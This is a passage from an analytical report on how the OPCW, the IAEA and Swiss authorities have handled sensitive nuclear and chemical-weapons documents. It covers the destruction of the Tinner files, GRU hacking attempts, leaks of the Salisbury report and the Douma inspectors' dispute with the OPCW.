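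The justice ministry warned that the plans could be used to build weapons that would endanger millions of people. An IAEA expert met the justice minister and the delegation's chairman on 15 July to check the descriptive sheets. He confirmed that the sheets described the pages correctly and that the pages were the most dangerous in the collection. But he said that the pages did not contain everything needed to build a weapon, and that international law did not prevent Switzerland from using them in a prosecution as long as they stayed out of public view.

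The government had reason to worry about a trial, which would let more people read the papers, including defence lawyers and the Tinners, who were accused of selling this kind of knowledge. But the delegation reasonably thought that a sovereign state must be able to keep fewer than a hundred pages safe, and that Swiss criminal procedure already allowed access to be restricted. The IAEA also said that Switzerland could store the papers safely, according to Swissinfo's *Ministers refuse to release nuclear-bomb file*. The government also had little basis for claiming urgency, since it had by then taken half a year to decide.

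*Affaire Tinner* (Conseil fédéral, 2009), the cabinet's formal reply, records that on 17 June the cabinet agreed with parliament's delegation that it should use its emergency powers with restraint and only after thoroughly examining the circumstances. Only a week later, it relied on the 2007 emergency order to destroy the plans, without weighing the interests again. The cabinet also rejected the delegation's request for a strategy for preparing such secret decisions across ministries, saying that its existing arrangements had proved effective.

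On 27 July the cabinet agreed to wait before destroying the plans, though the minister still ruled out showing the originals to the courts. The cabinet eventually put off destroying all the copies until the judgments were final.

### How the case ended

Prosecutors rebuilt enough of the case to charge the three Tinners in December 2011. The family admitted in a plea bargain to helping Libya's nuclear weapons programme, and the Federal Criminal Court accepted the deal on 25 September 2012. Urs and Marco received prison terms equal to the time they had already spent in custody, which was more than four years for Urs and more than three for Marco. Friedrich received a two-year suspended sentence.

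The court did so reluctantly. Its president, Walter Wüthrich, thought the penalties too low, especially for the father, and called the destruction of the files extremely questionable. But he saw a high risk that an ordinary trial would collapse, partly because the loss of so much evidence would raise doubts about its fairness. The judges had evidence that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, mostly from Khan's network. They could not establish how much was left, because most of the accounts were gone and the United States gave no legal help.

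In March 2013 Switzerland destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision. The exceptions were a few papers on uranium enrichment, which it gave to the IAEA at the agency's request, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. The agency was therefore willing to hold some sensitive technology itself, but it had twice declined to take the weapon plans.

### Sealing, destroying or keeping

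None of the ways of handling these papers could recover a copy the authorities did not know about. An official quoted by ISIS (2008), the research group Albright founded, asked how anyone could recover the digital designs without knowing who had them. The Tinners refused to tell Swiss investigators where the designs were, and in 2012 Albright and Rietz wrote that the family was still suspected of having some.

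The Swiss government may have lost its best leads to other copies of the designs when it destroyed the computer records and accounts along with the weapon plans. The computers might have shown when somebody opened a design, copied it or sent it on, and the accounts might have shown who paid. If the government had sorted the files first, it could have removed the plans and kept the records of who had handled them.

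Sealing papers with a nuclear-armed state preserves more evidence, provided that the state has no stake in the case. The United States was a reasonable custodian for Libya's drawings but would have been a poor one for the Tinner files, which contained evidence about its own intelligence service. A seal would have shown the Swiss whether anyone had opened the box, but could not have made the United States return it. Britain or France might have been a better choice, at least for the plans. The cabinet's objection about sovereignty would still have applied, since a Swiss court would have needed a foreign government's cooperation to see its own evidence.

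Keeping the papers for the courts serves justice best, but it depends on competent record-keeping, because a government cannot protect or destroy copies it has lost track of. The archive room in the prosecutors' building had a locked door and an alarm, and there is no sign that anyone stole the binders. But the weapon plans stayed there for more than two years, and for the last few months the government believed it had destroyed them.

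It would have been better to list every copy first, then seal the weapon plans separately, let the judges consult them if a description was not enough, and destroy them after the final judgment. The IAEA's legal advice of June 2009 allowed for this, and Switzerland eventually did part of it. An assessment body could do the same with papers it needs for a particular task, by naming the task when it receives them and destroying them when the task is done. It could not do this with its main assessments, because it would need them for as long as the danger lasted. It would have to choose a permanent custodian for those in advance and log every electronic copy from the first draft.

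South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Officials also destroyed the design papers, without observers, and President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. Destroying the papers kept the designs from foreign inspectors, but the IAEA then could not use them to check the government's account. Inspectors instead examined the enrichment plant's operating records, measured the nuclear material and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. They found no sign that South Africa had kept a weapon. They could check this way because a nuclear weapon needs material that inspectors can weigh and compare with production records. If a government claimed to have destroyed its only copy of a dangerous set of instructions, inspectors would have no such material to measure.

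## Spying on the agencies and disclosure by member states

The weapon plans in the Swiss archive were at risk because officials had lost count of the copies. The OPCW and the IAEA also have to protect their papers from people trying to obtain them, and several of the known suspects work for governments that belong to the agencies. The United States used UNSCOM to gather its own intelligence in Iraq. In 2018 Dutch officials accused Russia of trying to hack the OPCW's computers from a car park.

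### The car park in The Hague

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain identified the poison as Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At Britain's request, the OPCW took its own samples and sent them to four outside laboratories. Its report of 12 April confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

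The next day, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russians close to OPCW headquarters. The defence minister identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Defence, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague*, 2018). In a car outside the hotel next door, they had set up equipment to intercept and manipulate wifi traffic, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). The Dutch escorted them out of the country that day.

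American prosecutors charged the four men and three other GRU officers that October. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the group usually first tried to steal staff passwords with deceptive emails. If that failed, or the stolen account could not open the right files, a team travelled to the target, broke into a wireless network from nearby and passed the access to colleagues in Russia. Prosecutors allege that two of the men used this method in 2016 at a hotel in Lausanne where a Canadian anti-doping official was staying, and that their colleagues then used the official's laptop to reach the anti-doping organisation's network in Canada. An OPCW inspector working in a hotel could be exposed in the same way, even if the headquarters in The Hague were secure.

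The four were travelling on diplomatic passports. The prosecutors say they intended to go on to Spiez in Switzerland, where an OPCW-accredited laboratory was analysing the Salisbury poison.

Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman called the allegations "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). No court has tested the allegations, including the American charges, but the physical evidence is strong. The men left their equipment behind, and its data showed that it had connected to the Lausanne official's hotel network on the dates of that intrusion. Investigators also traced the equipment to Brazil and Malaysia.

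The Dutch account describes preparations for an attack, so the four apparently took nothing from the OPCW, though someone else could already have done so. The OPCW said it had seen "increased cyber-related activities" since the start of 2018, according to The Express Tribune's *Chemical weapons watchdog says target of growing cyber activities* (2018), but that phrase could cover anything from failed phishing emails to theft.

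### Paying for security

The Dutch government made the operation public on 4 October. Eight days later the Director-General asked member states for a special fund for cybersecurity, physical security and business continuity, which means keeping the organisation working through an emergency. The OPCW's *Request for the Establishment of a Special Fund* (2018) justifies the fund by citing several critical findings that the internal auditors had made about continuity planning. It also mentions new threats in general terms, but not the GRU operation, although the timing suggests that the request was a response to it.

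The sum, €777,175, came from money left over from 2016 so that members would not have to pay higher contributions. The OPCW's budget decision (2018) confirms that member states approved the transfer in November. They also voted 99 to 27 to raise the 2019 budget by 2.4 per cent, partly for cybersecurity, according to a British ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018). The votes against are poor evidence that anyone opposed better security, because the same budget paid for new powers to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which Russia and Iran were trying to block (Gulf Times, *Chemical arms body wins more funding*).

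In 2020 Britain gave another £1 million, which the OPCW (2020) divided between cyber resilience and a new chemistry centre. Leftover money and gifts can buy equipment, but the equipment needs maintenance every year. In November 2026 the current Director-General warned that late contributions might force the OPCW to suspend operations from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

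### The control sample

On 14 April 2018, the day after the Dutch expelled the four men, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, disclosed some of the Spiez laboratory's findings in a speech. He said that Moscow had received confidential information from the laboratory, and that the Salisbury samples contained BZ and one of its precursors. BZ incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. He also said that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals and that Russia had never developed it, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that he thought the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better and that he asked why the OPCW had left it out of its report. Tsoy reported in The Insider that Lavrov also admitted, near the end of the speech, that the Swiss had found Novichok.

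Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's Director-General, answered on 18 April in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the BZ precursor came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory had prepared, and that it had "nothing to do with" the samples from Salisbury. Two laboratories had found the precursor and reported it, as they should have.

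The OPCW tests a laboratory by sending it a control sample, which contains a known chemical, along with the real samples. If the laboratory finds the chemical, the OPCW has more reason to trust its other results, but if it misses the chemical or reports it in the wrong sample, the OPCW knows that something has gone wrong. The test works best when the laboratory cannot tell which sample is the control, so its report may list the planted chemical in the same way as a real finding. Someone who quotes only that part of the report can present a successful quality check as evidence about the crime.

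The OPCW took four days to answer the claim Lavrov made in his speech. On the day of the speech, the Spiez laboratory posted a message saying that only the OPCW could comment, but added that it had no doubt Britain's laboratory had identified Novichok. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) records that Spiez's spokesman later told Russian media that the laboratory was "contractually bound to the OPCW for confidentiality" and could neither confirm nor deny Lavrov's account. The OPCW had also refused a Russian request to name the laboratories it used.

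The OPCW was free to speak, but Üzümcü told the Council that the Secretariat did not reply publicly even to critical statements by member states' officials. It preferred to explain itself in meetings. It also did not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal who had done the analysis, so it could not refute Lavrov by publishing the page he had used.

When Üzümcü corrected the accusation by explaining the BZ precursor, he also confirmed that Lavrov had real information and revealed what was in a confidential control sample. Saying nothing would have kept both facts confidential but left the accusation unanswered. Arms Control Law called the answer an unusually sharp rebuke, but the published text doesn't name Lavrov or announce an investigation into how he got the results.

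Nobody has shown publicly how he got the findings. The team in The Hague is an unlikely source, since the Dutch stopped it before it could enter the OPCW's network or travel to Spiez. Russia could have obtained them through an earlier intrusion, from someone at a laboratory or in the Secretariat, or from another government.

A thief can also alter a stolen text, which is even harder to correct than a line quoted out of context. American prosecutors allege that the GRU published medical records and emails stolen from anti-doping bodies, some of them altered, and contacted about 186 reporters to promote them. The owner of an altered document can prove the change most easily by releasing the original, but a confidentiality rule may forbid that. An assessment body could prepare by writing a public version of each paper alongside the restricted one, and by explaining in advance any procedure that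 an outsider could misrepresent. If the OPCW had routinely told the public that laboratories receive control samples containing unrelated chemicals, the BZ claim would have been much easier to answer.

### The Salisbury report in Vienna

Britain had asked the OPCW to send its classified report on the Salisbury poison to every other member state. This helped Britain show other governments that its accusation had a basis, but it also put a document containing the Novichok formula into many foreign ministries.

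Austrian prosecutors accused Johannes Peterlik, then the most senior civil servant at Austria's foreign ministry, of requesting the report in October 2018 without an official need. They said he had shown several OPCW documents to Egisto Ott, a former intelligence officer. Ott was also accused of passing secrets to Jan Marsalek, an executive of the German payments company Wirecard who later fled and is suspected of working for Russian intelligence. *Austrian court acquits ex-official Johannes Peterlik over Novichok document leak* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that a Vienna court acquitted Peterlik in April 2026 and that prosecutors said they would appeal. *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Ott was convicted in a separate trial the next month of spying for Russia, which included helping it hunt down opponents and selling it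 state laptops and phones.

Classified material does seem to have leaked. City A.M.'s *Wirecard executive ‘touted Russian nerve gas documents’* reports that the Financial Times examined documents that included the formula, and that Marsalek had used them to impress traders in the summer of 2018. If that date is right, the documents could not have come from the October request. They might have come from an earlier request in Vienna or from a different government's copy.

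Prosecutors argued that the alleged disclosure had endangered Austria's "trustworthy cooperation with international authorities" (Malay Mail, 2025). The OPCW would not be able to tell from its own access logs which member state's copy had leaked.

### Telephone calls and an old server

The known incidents at the IAEA exposed less formal material. On 12 December 2004 the Washington Post reported, citing three American officials, that the Bush administration had dozens of intercepts of phone calls between ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, and Iranian diplomats. The officials said the administration was searching them for grounds to remove him (Linzer, 2004, *IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped*). ElBaradei had questioned American evidence about Iraq's nuclear programme, and some officials now thought he was too soft on Iran.

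The officials spoke anonymously and ElBaradei declined to comment, but the officials were describing their own government's conduct, which makes them more credible than a rival accusing it. Three officials who had read the intercepts said they had found nothing improper in them, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei*. The story probably helped ElBaradei. A European diplomat told Dawn that it "only reinforces ElBaradei", and he later stood unopposed for a third term, according to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*.

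The Week's *U.S. spied on IAEA* quotes Gwozdecky, the IAEA's spokesman, as saying, "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on." The assumption is sensible, but it limits what a Director General can do by telephone. Someone listening to a call with a state under investigation could learn what the agency already knows, what it plans to ask next, and what it might accept, all without opening a classified file.

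In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published stolen contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA. It wanted the agency to investigate Israel's nuclear activities. DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reports that the IAEA acknowledged the theft and said the data came from an old server it had shut down some time before. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) says that nobody had wiped the server, and that the hackers made vague threats against the people listed if they did not sign a petition.

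The group soon released more data and claimed access to "highly sensitive information". Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, had said the day before that he was confident nobody had stolen sensitive information about inspections, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. The public evidence supports only the theft of contacts and some other data. It also doesn't show who was behind the group, whose Persian name could have been chosen by anyone.

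A list of experts is still worth protecting. A foreign intelligence service can use it to choose whom to befriend, bribe or threaten, and those people may know things the agency never wrote down. An assessment body would have this problem with its outside reviewers, particularly if only a few people understood a paper's subject.

| Incident | What the evidence establishes | Who is blamed | What got out |
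|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW network, 2018 | The Dutch seized wifi equipment near headquarters | The GRU, by the Dutch, British and US governments; Russia denies it | Nothing known |
| Spiez findings, 2018 | Lavrov disclosed them; the OPCW confirmed that laboratories had reported the precursor | Lavrov for the disclosure; his source is unknown | Confidential laboratory results |
| Salisbury report, 2018 | The Financial Times saw papers containing the formula | Austrian prosecutors accused an official, whom a court acquitted | Apparently classified OPCW papers |
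| ElBaradei's calls, reported in 2004 | Anonymous US officials described the intercepts | The United States, by its own officials | Conversations |
| IAEA server, 2012 | The IAEA acknowledged the theft | Parastoo, whose members are unknown | Contacts; the group's claim to hold more is unproved |

### Intrusions in 2025 and 2026

Neither agency appears to have announced an intrusion in 2025 or 2026. This is weak reassurance, because the public seldom learned of the earlier incidents from the agencies. The Dutch government revealed the operation in The Hague after nearly six months, American officials told a newspaper about ElBaradei's calls, and the hackers themselves published the IAEA's contacts. A spy who wanted only to read the files would also have no reason to reveal the intrusion.

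Hackers have also targeted the governments that receive the agencies' papers. In August 2026 the security company Recorded Future linked, with moderate confidence, a campaign against European government and diplomatic organisations to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with the GRU (The Hacker News, *APT28-Linked HOOKEDGE Backdoor Targets European Government and Diplomatic Organizations*, 2026). In November, hackers took staff contact details from the foreign ministry of Austria, which hosts the IAEA (Paganini, *Cyberattack on Austrian Foreign Ministry Exposes Diplomatic Staff Data*, 2026). Neither report shows that OPCW or IAEA files were taken. But foreign ministries may hold copies of OPCW declarations, and spies can seek reactor designs from the companies that drew them. The American charges of 2018 accuse one GRU officer of preparing to steal passwords from Westinghouse,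 which builds reactors.

### When the suspect is a member

Russia was on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2018, and the United States was on the IAEA's Board in 2004. Neither agency has police or a counter-intelligence service with powers of arrest, so both depend on their host countries to stop spies. The Dutch were able to do so quickly, but they expelled the men, who had diplomatic passports, and did not try them.

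Austria's law had a bigger gap. Spying on an international organisation in Vienna was not a crime unless it was directed against Austria's own interests, according to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* (2026). A draft law of March 2026 would punish spying on organisations based in Austria with six months to five years in prison. The founders of an assessment body should ask for such a law before they choose a host.

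If the OPCW's Director-General asked the Executive Council to act against a government suspected of leaking, that government could not veto the decision, because the Council decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of its members. But the Director-General would have to show the members the evidence. If the evidence came from a friendly intelligence service, that service might refuse to let the suspected government see it, and the other members would then have to vote without seeing it either.

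Members can also refuse to elect a government to the Council. Russia failed to win a seat for the 2026 to 2028 term, its third failure in a row, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. Ukraine's foreign minister said the vote kept out a "systematic violator" of the convention, a charge more about chemical weapons than espionage. The OPCW also suspended Syria's voting rights over chemical weapons and restored them in July 2026 after the change of government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

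These penalties reduce a state's influence but do little to protect secrets, because every OPCW member has a right to the others' declarations, whether or not it sits on the Council. Removing that right would be a more severe penalty, and the state would probably respond by withholding its own declarations or refusing inspections. The agency might then lose more information than it protected. Confronting a large contributor can also put funding at risk, and an agency can lose a lot when one government stops paying. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, though there is no sign that a dispute about spying caused this.

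It is easier to withhold the most sensitive material from every member from the start. The OPCW does this with the laboratories' full reports, so when Russia wanted them, it could not complain that other members had received them. The OPCW's own Salisbury report, however, went to every member and included the nerve agent's formula. An assessment body could send members its conclusions and keep the dangerous details in a reading room, where staff would know who had seen them. It would have to adopt this rule before it suspected anyone, because a restriction introduced after an incident would look like an accusation against one government.

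## The Douma leaks at the OPCW, 2018 to 2026

The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside the organisation. Two inspectors disagreed with colleagues about a chemical attack in Syria, and documents supporting their view reached the public in 2019. The OPCW treated this as a breach of confidentiality, while the inspectors' supporters said the documents exposed a cover-up. Whether the inspectors broke the secrecy rules is a separate question from whether they were right about the science.

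### The attack and the official findings

The attack took place on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. First responders said 40 people were killed, according to The Jordan Times. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and fired missiles at suspected chemical weapons sites. Russia and Syria said the incident was staged as a pretext for the strikes. Much of the later argument concerned two yellow gas cylinders, one on a bed under a damaged roof and the other on a balcony.

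The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which could decide whether anyone had used a chemical weapon but not who had done so. The mission issued an interim report in July 2018 and a final report on 1 March 2019, which ran to 106 pages, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. In 2023 a separate OPCW team with the power to assign blame attributed the attack to at least one Syrian air force helicopter, as Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* recounts. (Al-Bab is a website on Arab affairs that is highly critical of the two inspectors.)

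### What came out in 2019

Ian Henderson, an engineer who had first joined the OPCW in 1997, wrote a 15-page assessment of the cylinders. He thought it more likely that somebody had placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had faked the attack. It was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the mission's final report, which did not mention it. On about 13 May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who disputed the Syrian government's guilt, published the assessment on its website. The OPCW suspended Henderson two days later, shortly before his contract was due to end, and had him escorted from the building.

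At first the press office said only that it was investigating. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, gave member states a fuller answer on 28 May, which the OPCW published the following week. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* quotes his two reasons for leaving the paper out of the final report. The first was that the paper pointed towards who was responsible, and assigning responsibility was outside the mission's mandate, so he had arranged for Henderson to submit it to the new team that would do so. The second was that three outside experts had analysed the ballistics data independently and all reached the conclusions in the final report.

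The second reason is the better one. How the cylinders arrived does bear on blame, since the rebels had no aircraft, but the mission had studied that question and published its answer. Henderson's different answer was therefore hardly outside the mandate. Not mentioning his paper also made the leak more damaging. A 2019 opinion piece, *The evidence we were never meant to see*, compared people's trust in the OPCW to their trust in the Red Cross, and accused the OPCW of having "deliberately concealed" the paper. If the final report had included a paragraph explaining that a staff engineer disagreed, and why the experts did not accept his view, the leak would have revealed much less.

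Russia may have had the paper before the public did. On 26 April it had sent the OPCW a critique that repeated several of Henderson's points in nearly the same words. Henderson had written that "there is a higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed", and the Russian letter stated that "there is a high probability that both cylinders were placed" there manually. Al-Bab lists several such pairs. They are good evidence that Russia had seen some version of the text, but they don't show how Russia got it.

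The second set of papers came from Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft report. In October 2019, using the name "Alex", he presented his evidence to a panel in Brussels that included José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General. The Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks, had organised the meeting. In late November WikiLeaks published an email in which "Alex" expressed his "gravest concern" that the mission's report misrepresented the facts. Nine more documents followed over the next few weeks. Arias told the OPCW's annual conference that he stood by the report, and that it was normal for members of a team to "express subjective views".

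One of the documents was Whelan's draft, which listed a "non chemical-related event" as one possible explanation of the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack. Press reports had said that Whelan claimed the draft described Douma as a "non chemical-related event". Nobody outside the OPCW could correct that exaggeration while the draft was secret.

### The investigation

Arias opened an investigation in July 2019 under the OPCW's breach procedure. The Deputy Director-General led it with two outside investigators, according to opening remarks to member states (OPCW, 2020). The team interviewed 29 people, including some from outside the organisation, and recorded the formal interviews if the witness agreed. They also read emails and forensically examined a USB drive. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), published on 6 February 2020,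 called the two men Inspectors A and B, although their identities were already widely known.

| | Inspector A (Henderson) | Inspector B (Whelan) |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the Douma work | Based at the Damascus command post; helped to take samples and measurements and to process the cylinders | Member of the mission; stayed in Damascus because he had not completed the training for field work; helped to draft the interim report |
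| Left the OPCW | May 2019 | August 2018 |
| Disclosures found | Highly Protected files to university professors; his assessment to at least seven colleagues with no need to know | Highly Protected information to OPCW staff after he had left, some of them with no need to know |
| Gave the assessment to the website | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| Response to the investigators | Refused to cooperate | Refused to cooperate, according to the OPCW; he set conditions for reviewing the draft report |

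Henderson had some reason to regard the cylinders as his job, because the OPCW had assigned him to list the Highly Protected information about them and work out what further studies would need. In July 2018 he approached companies about an engineering study without permission, and the mission's team leader told him not to contact outsiders. The investigators found that he still engaged university professors in August, let them believe that the OPCW had officially hired them, and visited them twice while on leave. He sent them drafts from his personal Gmail account.

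He also gave them the USB drive, which he said held only open-source material. The forensic study found documents and images on it that were Highly Protected at the time. This is the strongest evidence in the case because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on who was right about the cylinders. Henderson got written permission from a senior official to work with a university, but only in September, after the work had begun. According to the investigators, he told the official he would share only open-source material and did not mention the team leader's instruction. If so, the permission did not cover the protected files. Giving those files to the professors breached the OPCW's policy even if the professors never showed them to anyone else.

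The published evidence against Whelan is thinner. The investigators found that he kept approaching staff about Douma after his contract ended, but their report doesn't specify what he told them or how many people heard it. They also pointed out that he knew of Henderson's assessment before it was public, although Henderson finished it more than five months after Whelan left. That suggests somebody disclosed the paper to Whelan, which would be a breach by that person.

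The leak of the assessment to the website prompted the investigation, but nobody has publicly established who was responsible. Henderson would not name the colleagues he had shown it to, and said he was surprised but happy that it was published. Drafts had also gone to the professors.

The Fact-Finding Mission and the team assigning blame also each held a copy. The investigators could not trace the leak because there were so many possible sources, including a private email account. The OPCW instead punished disclosures it had discovered while looking for the leaker.

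The published findings also leave out the Brussels meeting and the WikiLeaks documents, which revealed far more than Henderson's paper had. According to Al-Bab, the inquiry widened to include Whelan because of WikiLeaks. In an article for The Grayzone, a website that has championed the inspectors, Whelan (2026) writes that the OPCW told him in August 2019 that he was a suspect, three months before WikiLeaks published anything. His date fits the report better, since its findings about him concern only his contacts with staff and his knowledge of the assessment.

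The OPCW judged the breaches deliberate and serious, and Arias barred Whelan from working there again. The organisation promised compulsory confidentiality training for all staff, with a signed declaration every year, and began comparing its rules with those of six other organisations. It also reviewed its code of conduct to consider adding duties to protect information. These measures were all meant to prevent another leak, and none gave inspectors a better way to challenge a finding.

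### Whether the OPCW suppressed dissent

Whelan's most serious complaint concerned the victims. In June 2018 he and colleagues consulted German military toxicologists, who thought the deaths did not fit chlorine poisoning. The victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle of two rooms, and to have foamed heavily at the mouth. Whelan's draft included the toxicologists' opinion, but the final report mentioned neither the opinion nor the meeting.

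The OPCW has since confirmed the omission. In Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’* (2026), the journalist Aaron Maté, a long-standing supporter of the inspectors, quotes from the OPCW's submission in Whelan's later court case. In it, the OPCW complained that Whelan's letters contained information from toxicologists that "was not included in the Final Report which was publicly released". Maté calls this an admission that the OPCW buried critical evidence, but the quoted passage does not explain why the OPCW left the evidence out. The mission might have had good scientific reasons for preferring other evidence, though it should then have given them.

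The OPCW's main reply is that the two inspectors had seen too little of the evidence. In the seven months after they stopped working on Douma, the mission did most of its analysis, examined many witness interviews, and received laboratory results and the outside experts' reports. This is a good reason to doubt Henderson's conclusion, because he never saw the experts' work on the same cylinders. It is a weaker answer to Whelan, who attended the meeting with the toxicologists and complained that the final report left out their opinion. The OPCW also stressed that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report, but he was objecting to the final one, which came out half a year after he left.

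Other parts of his case are weaker. According to Al-Bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019), the press reported that he ruled out chlorine partly because tests on samples from the alleged victims found no relevant chemicals, but nobody had expected those tests to reveal chlorine. In 2023 the team that assigned blame consulted a different toxicologist, who considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos.

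None of this affects whether the inspectors broke the rules, because the OPCW's definition of a breach does not depend on intention or effect. When Arias presented the investigation to member states, he mixed that question with whether the inspectors' conclusions were correct. He said that the inspectors were "not whistleblowers" and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The investigators had looked for unauthorised disclosures and had not tested the engineering or the toxicology.

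Russia and Syria took up the inspectors' cause. Russia had its critique of the final report issued as an official document, which forced the OPCW to publish a detailed reply, something it normally avoided. Russia also demanded the outside experts' reports. When the OPCW refused, to protect the experts, Russia suggested that there had been no experts. In January 2020 Russia convened an informal meeting of Security Council members, where Henderson appeared by video. He said that he held the OPCW "in the highest regard" and disliked being called a whistleblower, but that the final report was "a complete turnaround" from what the team had believed in July 2018. At a second meeting in September, he asked delegates not to describe the inspectors as part of anyone's disinformation campaign.

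Syria had also asked the OPCW's members to hold an open debate on Douma, as the Brussels panel had. Only Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua supported the request. The inspectors' most powerful allies were thus Syria, which was accused of the attack, and Russia, whose agents had tried to hack the OPCW. This made the inspectors' complaint easy for other governments to dismiss, although who supported the inspectors had no bearing on what the toxicologists had said.

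### The tribunal's judgment

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. It ruled for him in Judgment 5122, which attracted public attention about six months later, at the end of April 2026. The tribunal found that the OPCW had denied him due process and awarded him €20,000 in moral damages; he had first sought €350,000. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal also awarded him €2,000 in costs, and the OPCW's fault was that it had not properly told him the charges before it punished him.

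Almassian, who sides with Whelan, reports that the tribunal set aside disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. The second was probably the rejection of an internal appeal. Accounts differ on whether the tribunal's order also covered the investigation report. Whelan and Maté describe an order to reverse or withdraw the decision against him, but according to Al-Bab, the tribunal appears to have wanted the report withdrawn as well. The report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026. If the order covered only the punishment, the OPCW could comply and still leave the report online, but readers would continue to find an accusation of deliberate breaches there, even though no valid penalty is based on it.

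Both camps agree that the tribunal did not decide what happened in Douma, and neither reports a ruling on whether Whelan gave secrets to people who should not have had them. His supporters still hailed the judgment as a blow to what they call a cover-up, which repeats Arias's mistake in the other direction. The accounts of the case mention no claim by Henderson, and the judgment would not automatically clear him, because the reasons they give for it concern how the OPCW treated Whelan.

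The ruling does make Whelan's conduct during the investigation look more reasonable. The OPCW said he refused to cooperate, but he had answered its invitation by asking about the procedure and scope of the inquiry, which was reasonable if he had not been properly told the charges.

### Dissent under need-to-know

Henderson broke the rules by showing his assessment to seven colleagues, but an engineer who doubts an official finding should have someone else check the calculation. The need-to-know rule limited whom he could ask and kept him from seeing the three experts' reports, which might have changed his mind. Such a rule can prevent an organization from hearing sound objections and correcting mistaken ones.

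It can also be used to exclude someone who is still on the job. The OPCW told the tribunal that in July 2018 Whelan came to the mission's offices every day demanding to see member states' questions about the interim report, and that the team leader refused because Whelan had handed over his material on 12 July. Whelan says he asked once. He also quotes a letter in which Arias told him that he had remained part of the team until he finished the handover on 3 August. By that account, he was still a member when the team leader turned him away. He had also written much of the draft behind the interim report.

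Outsiders had even less information to judge by. The mission's public reports merged witnesses' accounts into one narrative and gave experts' conclusions without naming the experts or showing their working. Arias assured governments that the staff had considered diverse views, but nobody outside could see how the staff had resolved their differences. Whether managers had suppressed a correct analysis or rejected a bad one, the public would have seen a leaked paper, a final report that ignored it, and a refusal to release the evidence.

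Whelan tried to complain internally. He wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 and offered to fly to the Netherlands to meet him. The request went to the chief of cabinet, who, Whelan says, had been France's representative at the OPCW when France joined the missile strikes. Arias replied on 7 June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan emailed two officials who had attended the meeting with the toxicologists and so already knew what was said. They forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who answered, "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person." Whelan learned of this only because the OPCW submitted the exchange to the tribunal.

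By August an investigation was under way, so an instruction to avoid contact was defensible. The OPCW's treatment of the earlier letters is harder to justify. According to Maté, it counted sending them among its allegations against Whelan because they contained Highly Protected information. The Director-General settles disputes about access to such information. Whelan might have broken the rules on how to send it, but an employee who cannot safely describe a secret error to the head of the organisation has almost nobody else to tell.

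The OPCW had an internal watchdog, the Office of Internal Oversight, but it works "under the authority of the Director-General", according to the OPCW's *Office of Internal Oversight*. It began internal investigations only in 2021, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report of the Office of Internal Oversight* (2023), and had handled nine cases by the end of 2022. It sends its results to the Director-General, who decides what to do. The OPCW also issued a revised code of conduct in May 2022. Any protection these changes offer came too late for Henderson and Whelan, and a complaint about the Director-General's own decisions would still go to the Director-General. The Confidentiality Commission could not have helped, because it hears disputes involving states.

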